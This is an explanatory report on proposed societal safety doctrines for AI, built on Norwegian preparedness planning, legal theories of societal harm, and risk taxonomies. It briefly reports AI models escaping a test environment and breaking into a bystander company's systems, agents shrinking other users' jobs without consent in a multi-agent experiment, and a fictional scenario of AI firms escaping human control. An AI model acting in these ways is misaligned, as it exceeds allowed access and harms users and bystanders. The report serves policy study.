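# A Societal Safety Doctrine for AI: What Has Been Proposed and What It Would Cover

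## What is meant by a societal safety doctrine for AI?

A societal safety doctrine for AI is a standing set of principles for protecting a society's essential services, its institutions and its ability to recover from harm that AI causes or makes worse. It supplements the rules that protect individual users of AI products. The phrase is a label for a family of proposals, most of them from 2024 to 2026, framed as societal resilience, adaptation, preparedness or civil defence. As of December 2026, no government or international body appears to have adopted a doctrine under this name, and searches of the web, the news and research preprints turn up no use of the exact phrase. The nearest match is in *New Perspectives on the Societal Risks of AI* (Fetty, 2026), an account of a New York Academy of Sciences webinar whose moderator, Nick Dirks, wanted to move "from the recognition of risk to the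 readiness to respond".

No founding text sets out a societal safety doctrine for AI. A reader has to piece it together from a company's policy framework, a government team's research agenda, a chapter of an international report and scattered papers, each of which covers part of it.

### Doctrine, safety, security and resilience

A doctrine sets out in advance what to protect, what to protect it from, who should protect it, and in what order of priority. A fire brigade, for example, has already decided to rescue people first, then fight the fire, then save the furniture, so the crew does not debate priorities at the scene.

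Safety usually means protection from accidents, as when a kettle switches itself off after boiling dry. Security usually means protection from hostile acts, as with a lock on a front door. Resilience is the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, a household with torches, bottled water and a camping stove can cope with a power cut it could not have prevented.

Writers on AI depart from the usual split between safety and security. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with guidance from over 100 experts, defines an AI system as safe if it is unlikely to cause harm, whether through malfunction or malicious misuse. It reserves "security" for the system's resistance to tampering and leaks. Under these definitions, a chatbot that helps a poisoner has a safety problem, although the usual split would class it as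 a security problem.

Societal safety means a society's ability to keep its critical functions going, and to protect its people's lives and basic needs, under stress from any cause. The term already covered any cause in the Norwegian emergency planning that popularized it. Critical functions are services that a society cannot do without for long, such as power, water, health care, payments and communications.

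Bengio and colleagues give a working breakdown of resilience into resisting, absorbing, recovering from and adapting to shocks. In a cyberattack on a company, for example, a second login step makes a break-in less likely. If the attackers still get in, barriers between parts of the network contain the infection while backup systems keep essential work going. Offline copies of its data let the company rebuild without paying a ransom, and an incident report helps other firms change their defences.

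The glossary of the same report leaves "resist" out of its definition of resilience. This omission affects what a resilience programme would cover. Screening orders for synthetic DNA counts as resilience only if the definition includes resistance. Otherwise it is prevention, and a resilience programme might leave it to someone else. Most proposals use the broader definition.

### A product question and a societal question

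Whether a chatbot harms its user is a question about product safety. A tester can check the chatbot for such harm, and an injured user can complain or sue.

Suppose a country's hospitals all rely on the same few AI systems, and those systems fail on the same day. Whether the hospitals can keep working depends on how many share a supplier, whether staff can still do the work by hand, and whether anyone has practised for such a failure. Product tests can't settle this, because every copy may have passed its checks and run well until then.

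The premise is plausible. Garewal (2026), in *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold*, reports an American Medical Association survey that put AI adoption among physicians at 81%. But adoption doesn't imply dependence, since a doctor who uses AI only to draft an occasional letter could manage without it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, lists "critical overreliance" as a priority risk and gives energy grids, supply chains and telecommunications as examples. AISI's *Navigating the uncharted* also acknowledges that there are no reliable data on how different sectors use advanced AI. Without such data, probably nobody can yet answer the hospital question with confidence.

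The two questions overlap in places. AISI also lists emotional dependence on AI companions, which begins as harm to a user, and asks how harms to individuals could grow into wider crises. Other cases involve no user. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI was testing its own models' hacking skills when they got out of the test environment and broke into some of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A rule that protects a chatbot's customers would not have protected Hugging Face, which was a bystander.

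### The AI systems concerned

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone with enough hardware can run and alter it. Once people have copied a dangerous model, its developer cannot withdraw it, so a doctrine cannot rely on withdrawal as a safeguard.

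An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by taking actions on its own, such as sending messages, running code or placing orders. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects that agents might augment or even replace human workers. Agents change the risk to society because a faulty or hijacked agent can do damage directly, whereas an older chatbot needed a person to act on its bad advice.

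As of late 2026, the strongest of these systems can complete long technical tasks, including breaking into computers, with little human help. In spring 2026, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could complete one of AISI's multi-step simulated cyberattacks from start to finish. It was the second model to do so, and more capable models have followed. At the June webinar that Fetty describes, the alignment researcher Andrew Draganov said that the range of technical work he could hand to AI was growing every six months.

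### Who is making the proposals

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that controlling which AI systems developers build and how those systems spread gets harder as the number of developers grows, and that such controls block good uses along with bad ones. It recommends also adapting society so that a given AI capability does less harm.

Think tanks have also argued that resilience can give a country an advantage over its rivals. Jackson, writing for RAND, treats AI accidents as normal events and holds that even a modest edge in resilience could compound into a decisive competitive lead.

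AI companies want governments to invest in societal defences. Anthropic (2026), in its Advanced AI Framework, pairs legal duties for developers with public spending on measures such as disease surveillance, stockpiles and hardened infrastructure. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* lists societal resilience among the considerations that should inform democratic choices about frontier AI. Both firms sell AI, so it is convenient for them to recommend public spending on defences. But the first half of Anthropic's framework would bind Anthropic too, and one of its options would let a government agency stop a developer from releasing further models until it had corrected its violations.

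Safety institutes mostly supply evidence. AISI's Societal Resilience Team tracks how people use frontier systems in real settings, gives risk assessments to the British government, and funds outside research.

Civil-defence planning is the least developed strand. The closest work is *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), which covers situations where an AI system acts outside anyone's effective control and nobody can readily stop it. Its most useful idea is that the emergency response can itself do serious harm. If containing a runaway system requires restricting or shutting down critical infrastructure, a country has to be able to withstand the disruption.

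### The call for a wider idea of safety

On 20 February 2026, Virginia Dignum and Jeanna Matthews of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international computing society, hosted a session on moving from technical safety to societal impact at the AI Impact Summit in India. Dignum opened by criticising discussions of safety for dwelling on technical matters such as model alignment and benchmark scores. According to Digital Watch's record, *From Technical Safety to Societal Impact* (2026), she argued that AI systems also do harm because of the institutions, economies and politics around them, so a system can perform exactly as its designers intended and still hurt people.

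Lourino Chemane, who leads the drafting of Mozambique's national AI strategy, defined safety as "the protection of people, not only systems". Mozambique has adopted rules for data centres and cloud computing, and is reviewing its cybersecurity strategy and its framework for sharing data between public services.

Other speakers had different priorities. Yannis Ioannidis, ACM's president, wanted to regulate only the data that go into the technology and the uses that come out, not the technology itself, which he compared to a car that either works or doesn't. The comparison is odd because governments regulate cars as well as drivers. Jibu Elias, a researcher and activist, talked about Indian tribal languages that the big models do not cover and about a data centre drawing groundwater in a dry part of Telangana. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy said that attention had gone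 to weapons, cyberattacks and existential risk while people's rights and democratic participation were already suffering.

Sara Hooker, a co-founder of Adaption Labs who has built large models, objected to the wish that safety should be "everything to everyone". She said that builders face trade-offs and that somebody will always go unrepresented. She made the small, checkable request that model providers report which languages they cover and what they have not tested.

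The session is good but limited evidence of demand, because the speakers were invited to a panel whose title stated a thesis. Much of what they asked for, including fairer representation and less extraction, also goes well beyond keeping hospitals and payments running, so a doctrine could meet every aim in this section's definition and still leave Elias's villagers without water rights.

*From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) describes a review by Kasirzadeh and Balint Gyevnar of 383 peer-reviewed AI safety papers from before November 2023. Only a very small fraction dealt explicitly with human extinction, and roughly two thirds proposed or tested concrete fixes. Research was already broader than the public argument about it, but that breadth was in engineering and cybersecurity. Better engineering of AI systems doesn't settle what a hospital does when one of them stops working.

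### Five questions for any doctrine

It is fair to apply Hooker's demand for precision to all of these proposals. A doctrine must specify what it protects, what it protects against, who does the protecting, what means they use, and how to judge success.

**What to protect.** At its narrowest, a doctrine would protect critical functions and the lives that depend on them. Listing those functions is not enough, because they also depend on one another. Bengio and colleagues give the example of New York after Hurricane Sandy in 2012, when the airports reopened fairly quickly but flights stayed late because airline staff could not get to work by road or rail. A broader doctrine would also cover societal harm, meaning damage to an interest that people share, such as fair elections. That damage may exceed the sum of the injuries that individuals can prove. Each addition makes it harder to decide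 what to protect first.

The proposals differ widely on which harms society needs protection from. Anthropic wants developers to answer for biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. AISI's resilience team prioritises overreliance, emotional dependence, fraud and crime, and financial instability. The two lists have no items in common, partly because other AISI research areas cover cyber misuse and control. Still, a country that planned only from Anthropic's list could stockpile vaccines without preparing for a financial crash caused by AI trading agents.

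Slow harms fit neither list well. Robert Slone, chief scientist at the product-testing company UL Solutions, said at the June webinar that he worried about a gradual decline in critical thinking as people accept AI output without question. Such a decline has no clear starting point, so plans that are triggered only by a shock may never be put into action.

Jackson has options for everyone from individuals and firms to infrastructure operators and each level of government. Spreading responsibility this widely is sensible, but it also makes it likely that nobody will act. Bengio and colleagues point out that resilience benefits everyone a little, so each party has a reason to spend too little on it and wait for the others. At the summit, Rasmus Andersen of the Tony Blair Institute, which advises heads of government, argued that only government can bring together the partial views of engineers,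 industry and civil society, though he did not claim that governments do this well.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes three goals for resilience: making defence easier relative to attack (often with AI built for defensive use), teaching the public to recognise AI scams and propaganda, and helping institutions recover from disruption. The first can backfire because attackers can also use a tool that finds software flaws for defenders.

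Funding is also scarce. According to Bengio and colleagues, AISI's seed grants for protecting societal systems came to at most £4 million, compared with $33.9 billion of private investment in generative AI in 2024 alone. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but AI resilience is only one of the causes that money is meant to support.

The proposals are weakest on **how to judge success**. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* rates resilience measures as "highly tractable" compared with slowing AI development or solving alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably follow human intentions. Resilience measures may well be easier to start, but Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on how well most of them work against AI-related harm, and drew their own examples from precedents that had nothing to do with AI. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University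 of Southampton, told the February session that the remedy was a science of AI measurement, with shared data and studies that follow people over years, and that it would take time.

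## Where does the idea of keeping a whole society safe come from?

Governments were planning to keep whole societies running through wars and disasters long before they worried about AI. Most of the thinking behind this planning falls under four older concepts: Norway's *samfunnssikkerhet*, the "societal security" of international relations theory, the United Nations' human security, and Nordic total defence, which includes Cold War-style civil defence. They differ on what needs protection and who should provide it. Norway has turned some of this thinking into a system with lists, deadlines and named ministries, and its auditors have examined how well such plans work.

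### Samfunnssikkerhet

In Norwegian, *samfunn* means society and *sikkerhet* means both safety and security. Researchers writing in English often say "societal safety". Official translators have also used "societal security" and "civil protection", so an English reader can easily miss that documents using these different terms share one idea.

According to the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Societal safety in a new era*, the end of the Cold War let Norway give less weight to military preparations, but a hurricane in 1992 and large floods in 1995 showed that the country was poorly organised for civilian disasters. A commission on society's vulnerability, led by the former prime minister Kåre Willoch, reported in 2000. *A Contribution to Empirical Revitalization of the Samfunnssikkerhet Concept* (Høyland, 2018) lists natural disasters and transport accidents among the reasons for appointing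 the commission, along with concern about the year 2000, when many people feared a software fault might make computers fail everywhere at once.

The white paper that followed in 2002 defined samfunnssikkerhet, or societal safety, as a society's ability to maintain critical functions, protect lives and meet basic needs under stresses ranging from limited natural events to threats against the nation's independence.

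A definition that wide could take in most of what a state does. Olsen, Kruke and Hovden tried to set its limits in their 2007 paper *Societal Safety: Concept, Borders and Dilemmas*. Høyland credits them with three dimensions that any definition needs: extraordinary stress, complexity, and confidence. Drawing on their work and two other studies, he arrives at a concept that covers events which

- exceed the community's standard procedures,
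- threaten people's confidence that vital institutions can safeguard life, health and basic needs, and
- threaten the reliability of critical functions such as hospitals, electricity and water.

A poisoned reservoir that leaves a city without drinking water for a week meets all of these conditions, while a burst water main repaired the same day meets none. An official in a county governor's office, one of 18 people Høyland interviewed, made a similar distinction, excluding ordinary services under slight strain and including sudden events beyond normal preparedness.

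The Norwegian government had reworded the definition by its 2016–2017 white paper, *Risk in a safe society*, and it kept the new approach in another white paper in 2020. Samfunnssikkerhet became society's ability to protect itself against *incidents* that threaten fundamental values and functions and put lives at risk, whether caused by nature, error or malice. The older wording starts with what has to keep working rather than with incidents. It is probably better for AI, because a hospital whose staff slowly forget how to work without software has a serious problem even if it has never had an incident.

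### Identity, individuals and the nation at war

The Copenhagen School, a group of international relations scholars, uses "societal security" to mean something quite different, the protection of a community's identity, or its ability to remain recognisably itself. Theiler, in *Societal security*, traces the idea to Barry Buzan's 1983 book *People, States and Fear* and to work by Ole Wæver and others in 1993. A state can keep its borders and sovereignty while a people inside it fears disappearing through migration, absorption into a larger union or the pull of a stronger culture. The main actors are the community's leaders, who try to persuade others that its survival is at stake and that this justifies exceptional measures. The school calls this securitisation. Ole Andreas Engen of the University of Stavanger warns that Norway could overdo it.

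Engen (2025), in *Societal Safety and Security in Norway*, distinguishes societal safety, which deals with tangible dangers such as pandemics, terrorism and failing technology, from societal security, which deals with threats to identity and cohesion. Jibu Elias's complaint that the big AI models ignore Indian tribal languages is about societal security, since a language can fade without disrupting services such as hospitals. But Nordic officials often use "societal security" to mean keeping services going, and Sundelius (2005), in *A Brief on Embedded Societal Security*, used the term for a bridge between the security of the state and the safety of its people.

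Human security puts the individual first. The UN Development Programme set out the concept in its *Human Development Report* of 1994, which argued that security had for too long meant the security of territory. Human security covers chronic threats such as hunger, disease and repression, as well as sudden disruptions of daily life, under seven headings: economic, food, health, environmental, personal, community and political security. International bodies have to act as well as governments, because some people need protection from their own government. The concept is humane, but it is so broad that it offers little help in choosing between, for example, a vaccine stockpile and a jobs programme, since both count.

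Total defence protects the nation in a crisis or war. In Norway it combines military defence and civilian preparedness, and it involves almost everyone, including the armed forces, ministries, municipalities, companies and volunteers. Civilians support the military, which also helps them when it can.

Civil defence is the part that protects the population, and Norway still has sirens and shelters from the Cold War. Its more than 1,200 working sirens reach about half the population, mostly in the towns where planners put them decades ago. It also has just under 20,000 emergency shelters, with room for about 2.5 million people. In 1998 parliament agreed to pause shelter construction until the government had a new concept for protecting civilians, and Norway has not built a shelter since. Coverage shrank without any decision to abandon the shelters, because the population grew and some buildings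 were demolished. The shelters now cover about 45% of the population, compared with roughly 90% in Finland, 80% in Denmark and 70% in Sweden.

### How Norway's doctrine works

The shelter figures come from the Norwegian Ministry of Justice and Public Security's white paper *Total preparedness* (10 January 2025), in which the government proposed to start building shelters again. *Total preparedness* sets out what the country must protect, against what, and who is responsible, which makes it a useful working model even though it is not labelled a doctrine.

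The list of things to protect is based on earlier work by the Norwegian Directorate for Civil Protection (DSB). *Vital functions in society* (2017) starts with basic needs such as food, water, heat and security. It then sorts functions into three groups by what their failure would damage: the state's ability to govern, the security of the population, or the supply of goods and infrastructure services. Finally, it breaks each function into capabilities and specifies what society must be able to do at all times.

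A function counts as critical if losing it for seven days or less would endanger the population. The planners also assume that something else will go wrong during those seven days and that the emergency services will be needed. This is a sensible precaution because people still have heart attacks during a blackout.

Fourteen functions pass the test, including crisis management, defence, health and care, water and sewerage, financial services, power supply, electronic communications, transport and satellite-based services. Education is not on the list because a country could close its schools for a week without putting lives at risk, though it would suffer if they stayed closed for ten years. The seven-day rule keeps the list short enough to use, but it excludes functions whose loss does serious damage only slowly.

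The Norwegian Government's *Norwegian civil society equipped to deal with crisis and war*, the second part of the white paper, covers continuity requirements. It proposes a law with common security requirements for organisations important to how society functions. They would have to assess their risks, take security measures, prepare for emergencies, manage incidents and report serious ones. The government planned to build on two EU directives, NIS2 on cybersecurity and CER on the resilience of critical entities. Norway also has to meet seven baseline requirements that NATO members have agreed for civilian services, including energy, food and water, transport and communications.

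Four principles guide the division of labour: responsibility, proximity, equality and cooperation. In Norwegian practice, whoever runs a service in normal times also runs it in a crisis. The crisis is handled at the lowest level that can cope, by an organisation as similar as possible to the everyday one, and in cooperation with others. The white paper divides the duties as follows.

| Who | Main duties |
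|---|---|
| Ministries | Take charge of one area each, run a preparedness council with firms and volunteers, and assess strengths and weaknesses every year |
| Ministry of Justice and Public Security | Combine these assessments and recommend priorities to the government |
| Municipalities | Analyse local risks, keep a preparedness plan, hold exercises and manage local crises |
| Firms | Prepare to lose electricity, communications, water or suppliers, and plan how to keep producing |
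| Households | Be able to manage for a week |

### Power supply, step by step

Power supply is an example of this chain, which starts with the need for heat. DSB places power in the group for supplies and infrastructure, and splits it into electricity and district heating, which pipes hot water from a central plant to many buildings. Power supply meets the seven-day test because, in an outage in January, a Norwegian house with only electric heating would become dangerously cold in much less than a week. The water pumps, card terminals and phone masts around it would also run short of power.

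The proposed law would require electricity companies within its scope to assess what could cut the supply and plan for it. Such a plan includes being able to repair what breaks. The energy regulator followed this up in December 2025 with a report on repair preparedness, Frafjord (2025), in *Sikkerhet i kraftforsyningen*. The report starts from the white paper's requirement that civilian sectors be ready for the worst crises.

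The energy minister is responsible for a secure electricity supply. The Power Supply Preparedness Organisation existed before the white paper, and the Norwegian Government gives it as an example of the councils it wants in every critical area. Municipalities own some of the local electricity infrastructure and have to work out how a long power cut would affect their residents. Other businesses should plan to operate without electricity, or at least to stop safely. Households should have food and water for a week and another source of heat, or know where they could go to keep warm. If most people can manage for that week, emergency crews can concentrate on the people who need help.

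Somebody also has to decide, before a shortage, who gets electricity first. In Sweden, municipalities, regions and national agencies do this through a planning system called Styrel. *Sweden not sufficiently prepared for electricity shortages*, a summary from the Swedish research institute SNS, describes interview studies by Christine Große and Pär Olausson that found several deficiencies in the system. Styrel sat outside regular crisis management, and the authorities had postponed its latest review, even though an order of priority goes out of date if nobody maintains it.

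### What the auditors found

Norway's parliament resolved in 2016 to strengthen total defence. The National Audit Office of Norway's *Total Defence in security policy crisis and war* examined the results at local and regional level between 2020 and 2024. It found that civilian bodies were planning inadequately for crisis and war, and that exercises did not prepare them well enough to support the armed forces. The auditors called the justice ministry's follow-up "objectionable" because the problems had long been known, and criticised the defence ministry in the same terms. Only a summary is public, so outsiders can't see which places are worst off.

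One finding was that the ministries had not settled which resources the armed forces could count on in a crisis, or how to choose between military and civilian needs. Settling such questions is a central purpose of a doctrine. If the army and a hospital both expect to use the same trucks, one of them will be left without transport even if both have excellent plans.

The National Audit Office of Norway was harsher in December 2025, but on a narrower subject. Its *Resource utilisation and efficiency in the Norwegian Police Security Service (PST)* is about the domestic intelligence service, although NewsinEnglish.no's *PST and preparedness under fire* presented it as a verdict on the country's overall preparedness. The report found that PST's resources had not kept up with the threats and that the justice ministry had not done enough about it, even though PST had reported the gap. The auditors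 called this "highly objectionable", which the auditor general said was the strongest criticism available to him. Justice Minister Astri Aas-Hansen accepted that the service had faced great challenges, and pointed to large budget increases and changes in the law.

Both audits show that eight years of official priority had not produced the planning that parliament wanted. This is fairly strong evidence that having a written doctrine is not enough to make a country ready, though it cannot show how much worse things would have been without one. Both audits stop at 2024, so they do not cover the 2025 white paper.

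Some of the new measures could go the same way. The government wants every municipality to have a preparedness council or share one, and about 75% already had their own in 2024. In DSB's survey that year, 71% of municipalities had experienced a serious incident in the previous two years, but only 38% of the councils had been involved in crisis management and 37% in exercises. The councils also have no power to make decisions, so extending them to every municipality will be easier than making them effective.

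Money is another obstacle. In March 2026 the government told all 357 municipalities to update their emergency plans and prepare for possible armed conflict. Defence24, a defence news site, reported that many were so short of funds that they could barely keep schools open. In Sweden, the total defence analysis agency found that civil defence bodies still lacked clear mandates in 2025, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Unclear roles hinder civil defense*. The agency considered the tension between county boards and central authorities the biggest obstacle.

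### What carries over to AI

The most useful idea to borrow is planning around the functions a society needs to keep running. A grid company with spare transformers and trained repair crews is better able to repair damage, whether a storm, a saboteur or a faulty AI system caused it. This approach suits AI because nobody can list in advance all the ways it might go wrong. The Norwegian Government says that technology is challenging preparedness "in ways we cannot fully comprehend". Keeping a week's supplies at home and making a named ministry responsible for each function are worth borrowing for the same reason.

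AI is not one of the fourteen functions, but it could become one the way satellite services did. Transport, power, finance and telecommunications came to rely on satellite signals for position and time, and many of their customers never noticed. The signals are easy to jam. In eastern Finnmark, on the Russian border, the number of days with GPS outages rose from 20 in 2020 to 120 in 2022, and outages were almost daily in 2023. Norway now hosts an annual test at Andøya where companies and authorities expose their equipment to real jamming to see what fails. A similar test for AI would cut a hospital or a grid operator off from its AI supplier for a day, with advance warning. It would also begin to provide the figures on dependence that AISI says are missing.

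The comparison with GPS is limited because AI can also be the hazard. In flood planning, the hazard is separate from the pumps used to respond to it, but one AI model can be a hazard, a tool for responding to hazards, and part of the infrastructure at risk. Suppose criminals use AI agents to break into a power company. The company's security team uses an AI model to hunt for the intruders, and its control room uses the same model to forecast demand. If the criminals' agents run on that model too and the authorities have its developer shut it down, the criminals lose their agents, but the company also loses the model it uses to find them and to forecast demand.

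The responsibility principle also fits AI badly, because it assumes that whoever runs a service can control what the service depends on. A Norwegian hospital can maintain its own generator, but it can't repair an AI model that a foreign company runs on servers abroad, and the company may have no seat on any Norwegian preparedness council. AI doesn't belong to one sector either. Norway already divides the work of countering foreign influence operations among five ministries, and a fault in a widely used model could involve even more.

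Høyland describes research by Almklov and Antonsen, who argued that infrastructure companies can lose their own ways of recognising and handling danger as they standardise their products and services. If those companies all hand the same tasks to a few AI models, they might lose local knowledge faster, and they would also share the models' blind spots.

The Norwegian timetable is too slow for some AI risks and too short for others. Ministries assess their areas once a year, and owners have 72 hours to get a shelter ready, but AI agents can act within minutes, and their abilities change noticeably between annual assessments. The seven-day test could also miss a gradual loss of skill every year for a decade, because enough people would still remember how to do the work by hand.

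## Which harms do protections for individuals miss?

Norwegian emergency planning starts from the functions a country needs, while most law on harmful products starts from an injured person, who finds out who caused the injury and complains to a regulator or sues. This works well when a kettle catches fire, but poorly when a product does a tiny amount of damage to each of several million people or damages something that belongs to nobody in particular.

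### Individual, collective and societal harm

*Beyond the individual*, by the legal scholar Smuha (2021), sorts the harms of AI by whose interests they damage. Suppose police use a facial recognition system that often mistakes people of colour for suspects. A woman stopped because of a false match suffers individual harm. Collective harm is the total of such harms across the group. Smuha argues that the system also causes societal harm, because everyone, including people it never scans, has an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally.

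Her other examples are the manipulation of voters, which damages democracy, and AI advice to officials, which can damage the rule of law. An official deciding on welfare claims may not understand why a system recommends refusing one. If the official also has a long backlog, they may sign the refusal without properly reviewing it, and then nobody in practice takes responsibility for whether the decision was lawful. The claimant can appeal, but someone who has never claimed a benefit can't, even though they also rely on the state to follow its own rules.

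A sceptic might doubt that a society has any interests beyond those of its members. Smuha's practical argument survives that doubt, because it rests on the ways in which individual claims fail:

- People often don't know that an AI system has affected them, and would struggle to prove it (the knowledge gap problem).
- The harm to each person is too small to justify the cost of a case (the threshold problem).
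- People agree to a practice because they get something out of it, even if it harms others (the egocentrism problem).

Societal harm also tends to appear late and to build up from many small acts, so each contributor can plausibly deny having caused it. Ethicists call this the problem of many hands. Smuha finds this problem in AI among the components of a system, among the staff of an organisation that uses the system, and across networks of organisations.

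### An election without a provable victim

In a hypothetical country with 10 million voters, 4 million use the same chatbot to read about an election. Its answers lean slightly towards candidate B, which leads 1 user in 200, or 20,000 people, to switch their vote from A to B. Each switch takes a vote from A and gives one to B, so the margin moves by 40,000. If A would have won by 5,015,000 to 4,985,000, B now wins by 5,005,000 to 4,995,000.

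Hardly anyone could prove an injury. Most of the 20,000 believe they made up their own minds. They also found the chatbot useful and accepted its terms. The 6 million voters who never used it may have got the wrong government, but they have no contract with the company and no bad advice to show a court.

Candidate A does have an obvious injury, and many countries let candidates contest a result. But A would have to show that the chatbot changed at least 5,001 votes, which is hard because ballots are secret. A survey comparing 1,000 users with 1,000 non-users wouldn't settle it, because the sampling error on the difference would be more than 4 percentage points and the effect is half a point. Even a controlled trial that simply compared the votes of two groups would need roughly 157,000 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

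The result depends on the chatbot leaning one way. If 12,000 users switched from A to B and 8,000 from B to A, the margin would move by only 8,000 and A would still win. A regulator might therefore detect the lean by testing the chatbot's answers before polling day, without waiting for a voter to complain.

### What environmental law does differently

Pollution raises similar difficulties. A factory's discharge may do little damage to each resident, and some of its effects may reach people in other countries or future generations. EU environmental law therefore includes ways to act that don't require proof of personal injury, and Smuha proposes borrowing three of them for AI.

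One of the safeguards Smuha adapts from environmental law is public oversight. Before authorities approve a project likely to have significant environmental effects, someone has to assess those effects, and the public can comment. In the AI version, a public body that wanted to use AI in its decisions would first publish an assessment of the likely effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and take comments from anyone interested. Independent auditors could examine the system once it was running.

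Smuha also wants a new or existing agency to monitor AI's effects on society, over the long term as well as the short. It would gather independent information, as the European Environment Agency does on the state of the environment.

Smuha also wants rights that any member of society can use. The Aarhus Convention, a treaty on environmental rights, lets people obtain environmental information without giving a reason, comment on decisions, and go to court if authorities ignore those rights or break environmental law. In the election example, a campaign group could use an AI version of these rights to demand test results, if lawmakers extended the rights to private chatbots. Smuha says this extension deserves study, at least where a private service has become part of the public sphere.

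Smuha acknowledges a weakness in the comparison, which is that an oil spill is much easier to measure than a decline in the rule of law. She suggests breaking such interests into measurable parts, as the World Justice Project does in its Rule of Law Index. That seems workable for courts and government agencies, which keep records, but harder for a chatbot's political influence. She also warns that many societal risks aren't specific to AI, so a general remedy may sometimes work better than an AI law.

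She criticized the European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, because its ban on certain manipulative AI practices required physical or psychological harm to a person. A chatbot that swayed an election without causing its users either kind of harm would have escaped the ban. Lawmakers later changed the draft considerably.

### Sorting risks by who is accountable

Smuha's categories depend on who suffers, whereas in *TASRA* (2023), Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, classified risks by who is accountable. Most research papers on societal-scale risks at the time dealt with a single AI system pursuing the wrong goals. Critch and Russell also wanted to cover harm from many systems interacting and from people misusing systems that work properly. Their classification is a series of yes-or-no questions, and the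 first "no" determines the type of risk.

| Question about the technology | Type of risk if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Is one group primarily accountable for creating it? | Diffusion of responsibility |
| Did its creators expect a major impact on society? | Bigger than expected |
| Did they expect a substantial risk to society? | Worse than expected |
| Did they intend harm? | Wilful indifference |
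| Were they mainly acting for a state? | Criminal weaponisation (if yes, state weaponisation) |

Their real-world example of diffused responsibility is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped over $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes. People were able to reverse the damage afterwards.

In their fictional example, which ends worse, companies hand management over to AI because their rivals do, and automated companies prefer to deal with one another because it is faster. Eventually a group of mining, building, haulage and manufacturing firms can trade in a closed loop without any human involvement, which Critch and Russell call a "production web". By the time people are sure that the loop is using up the land and water they need, they depend on the same firms for their basic supplies. This is only a story, and it assumes that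 governments fail for years to act on what they see, but it doesn't require anyone to have a motive more unusual than keeping up with competitors.

Another story involves a chatbot closer to today's products. It gives people advice about stress, and a six-month trial finds that users almost never regret using it. More than half of people in their twenties then come to use it regularly. Whole groups of friends get the same advice, to get some distance from whatever is stressing them. They take it more seriously because their friends heard it too, and they leave their jobs or courses together. The trial missed this because it didn't recruit whole groups of friends.

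The election chatbot could fall into almost any row of the table, depending on what its makers knew and wanted. Knowing the row helps in deciding whom to regulate or punish, but a doctrine that protects elections has to work whichever row applies, including when investigators can't tell which one does.

### Algorithmic black swans

The legal scholar Noam Kolt (2024) used the term "algorithmic black swans" for large-scale harms from the widespread adoption of unsafe AI. The writer Nassim Taleb had popularised "black swan" as a term for an event with an extreme impact that is hard to predict but easy to explain in hindsight.

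Kolt argued that markets would not prevent harms to society at large, because developers race one another and don't bear the cost of those harms. He argued that the rules governments were then proposing wouldn't prevent them either. The White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights addressed its principles to "you", the individual, and Canada's draft AI law defined harm as injury, property damage or economic loss to an individual. Kolt found gaps in how the proposed rules dealt with general-purpose systems, the spread and misuse of AI, and the slow erosion of institutions. The law has changed since then. The finished EU AI Act, for instance, covers general-purpose models and defines systemic risk.

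Kolt's principles for preparedness have held up better. Governments should try to anticipate large-scale harm, use varied measures that won't all fail together, choose measures that can be expanded as the problem grows, keep testing new ones, and give worst cases more weight when they compare costs and benefits. The advice about variety matters most for a doctrine. If a hospital's backup for its AI system is another product built on the same model, one fault could disable both.

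The term "black swan" fits only loosely, because slow erosion isn't an event and a danger described in advance in a law review isn't wholly unforeseen. But governments can still use the advice without agreeing on which dangers count as black swans.

### When every user has their own agent

Diffused responsibility can now be illustrated with experiments as well as stories. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) reports experiments in which several users drew on one limited resource, either through a separate AI agent for each user or through a single agent that served everyone. The paper tested up to five frontier models on 77 scenarios across four simulated settings. The table gives results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 when users had separate agents that could message one another.

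| Setting | What users share | Separate agents | One shared agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research computing | An overnight budget too small for every job | 30% of the best possible value | 64% |
| Software release | Limited time to test and merge code | 81% of the best possible value | 92% |
| Clinic | A full appointment calendar | 70.5% of urgent cases handled properly | 84.3% |
| Personal assistant | A group order or booking | One user's special request met about half as often | Request met about twice as often |

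In the clinic, success meant booking the urgent patient in time and rebooking the routine patient who lost their slot.

In the computing task, agents tended to act less in larger groups. In groups of four, 66% of Claude Sonnet 5 agents acted at least once, but in groups of sixteen only 10% did. GPT and Qwen agents instead acted too freely, stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so a better result for the group can leave someone worse off without their consent.

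Communication between agents did not reliably help. In the clinic, for all but one model, agents with no message channel did at least as well as agents that could talk, though they could still read shared patient notes. In the personal assistant setting, the agent placing the order was sent the special request in at least 94% of completed runs. But it often checked out before reading its messages, and had seen the request by then in only 47–67% of those runs.

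Simple fixes worked in some cases. Stricter booking instructions raised the Opus 5 clinic teams to 95.3%, above the shared agent. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages fixed 73.1% of failed Opus 5 runs, compared with 45.5% for simply rerunning them. But the fixes differed between settings, and only someone who controls the shared platform can install them, while the open internet may have no one in that position.

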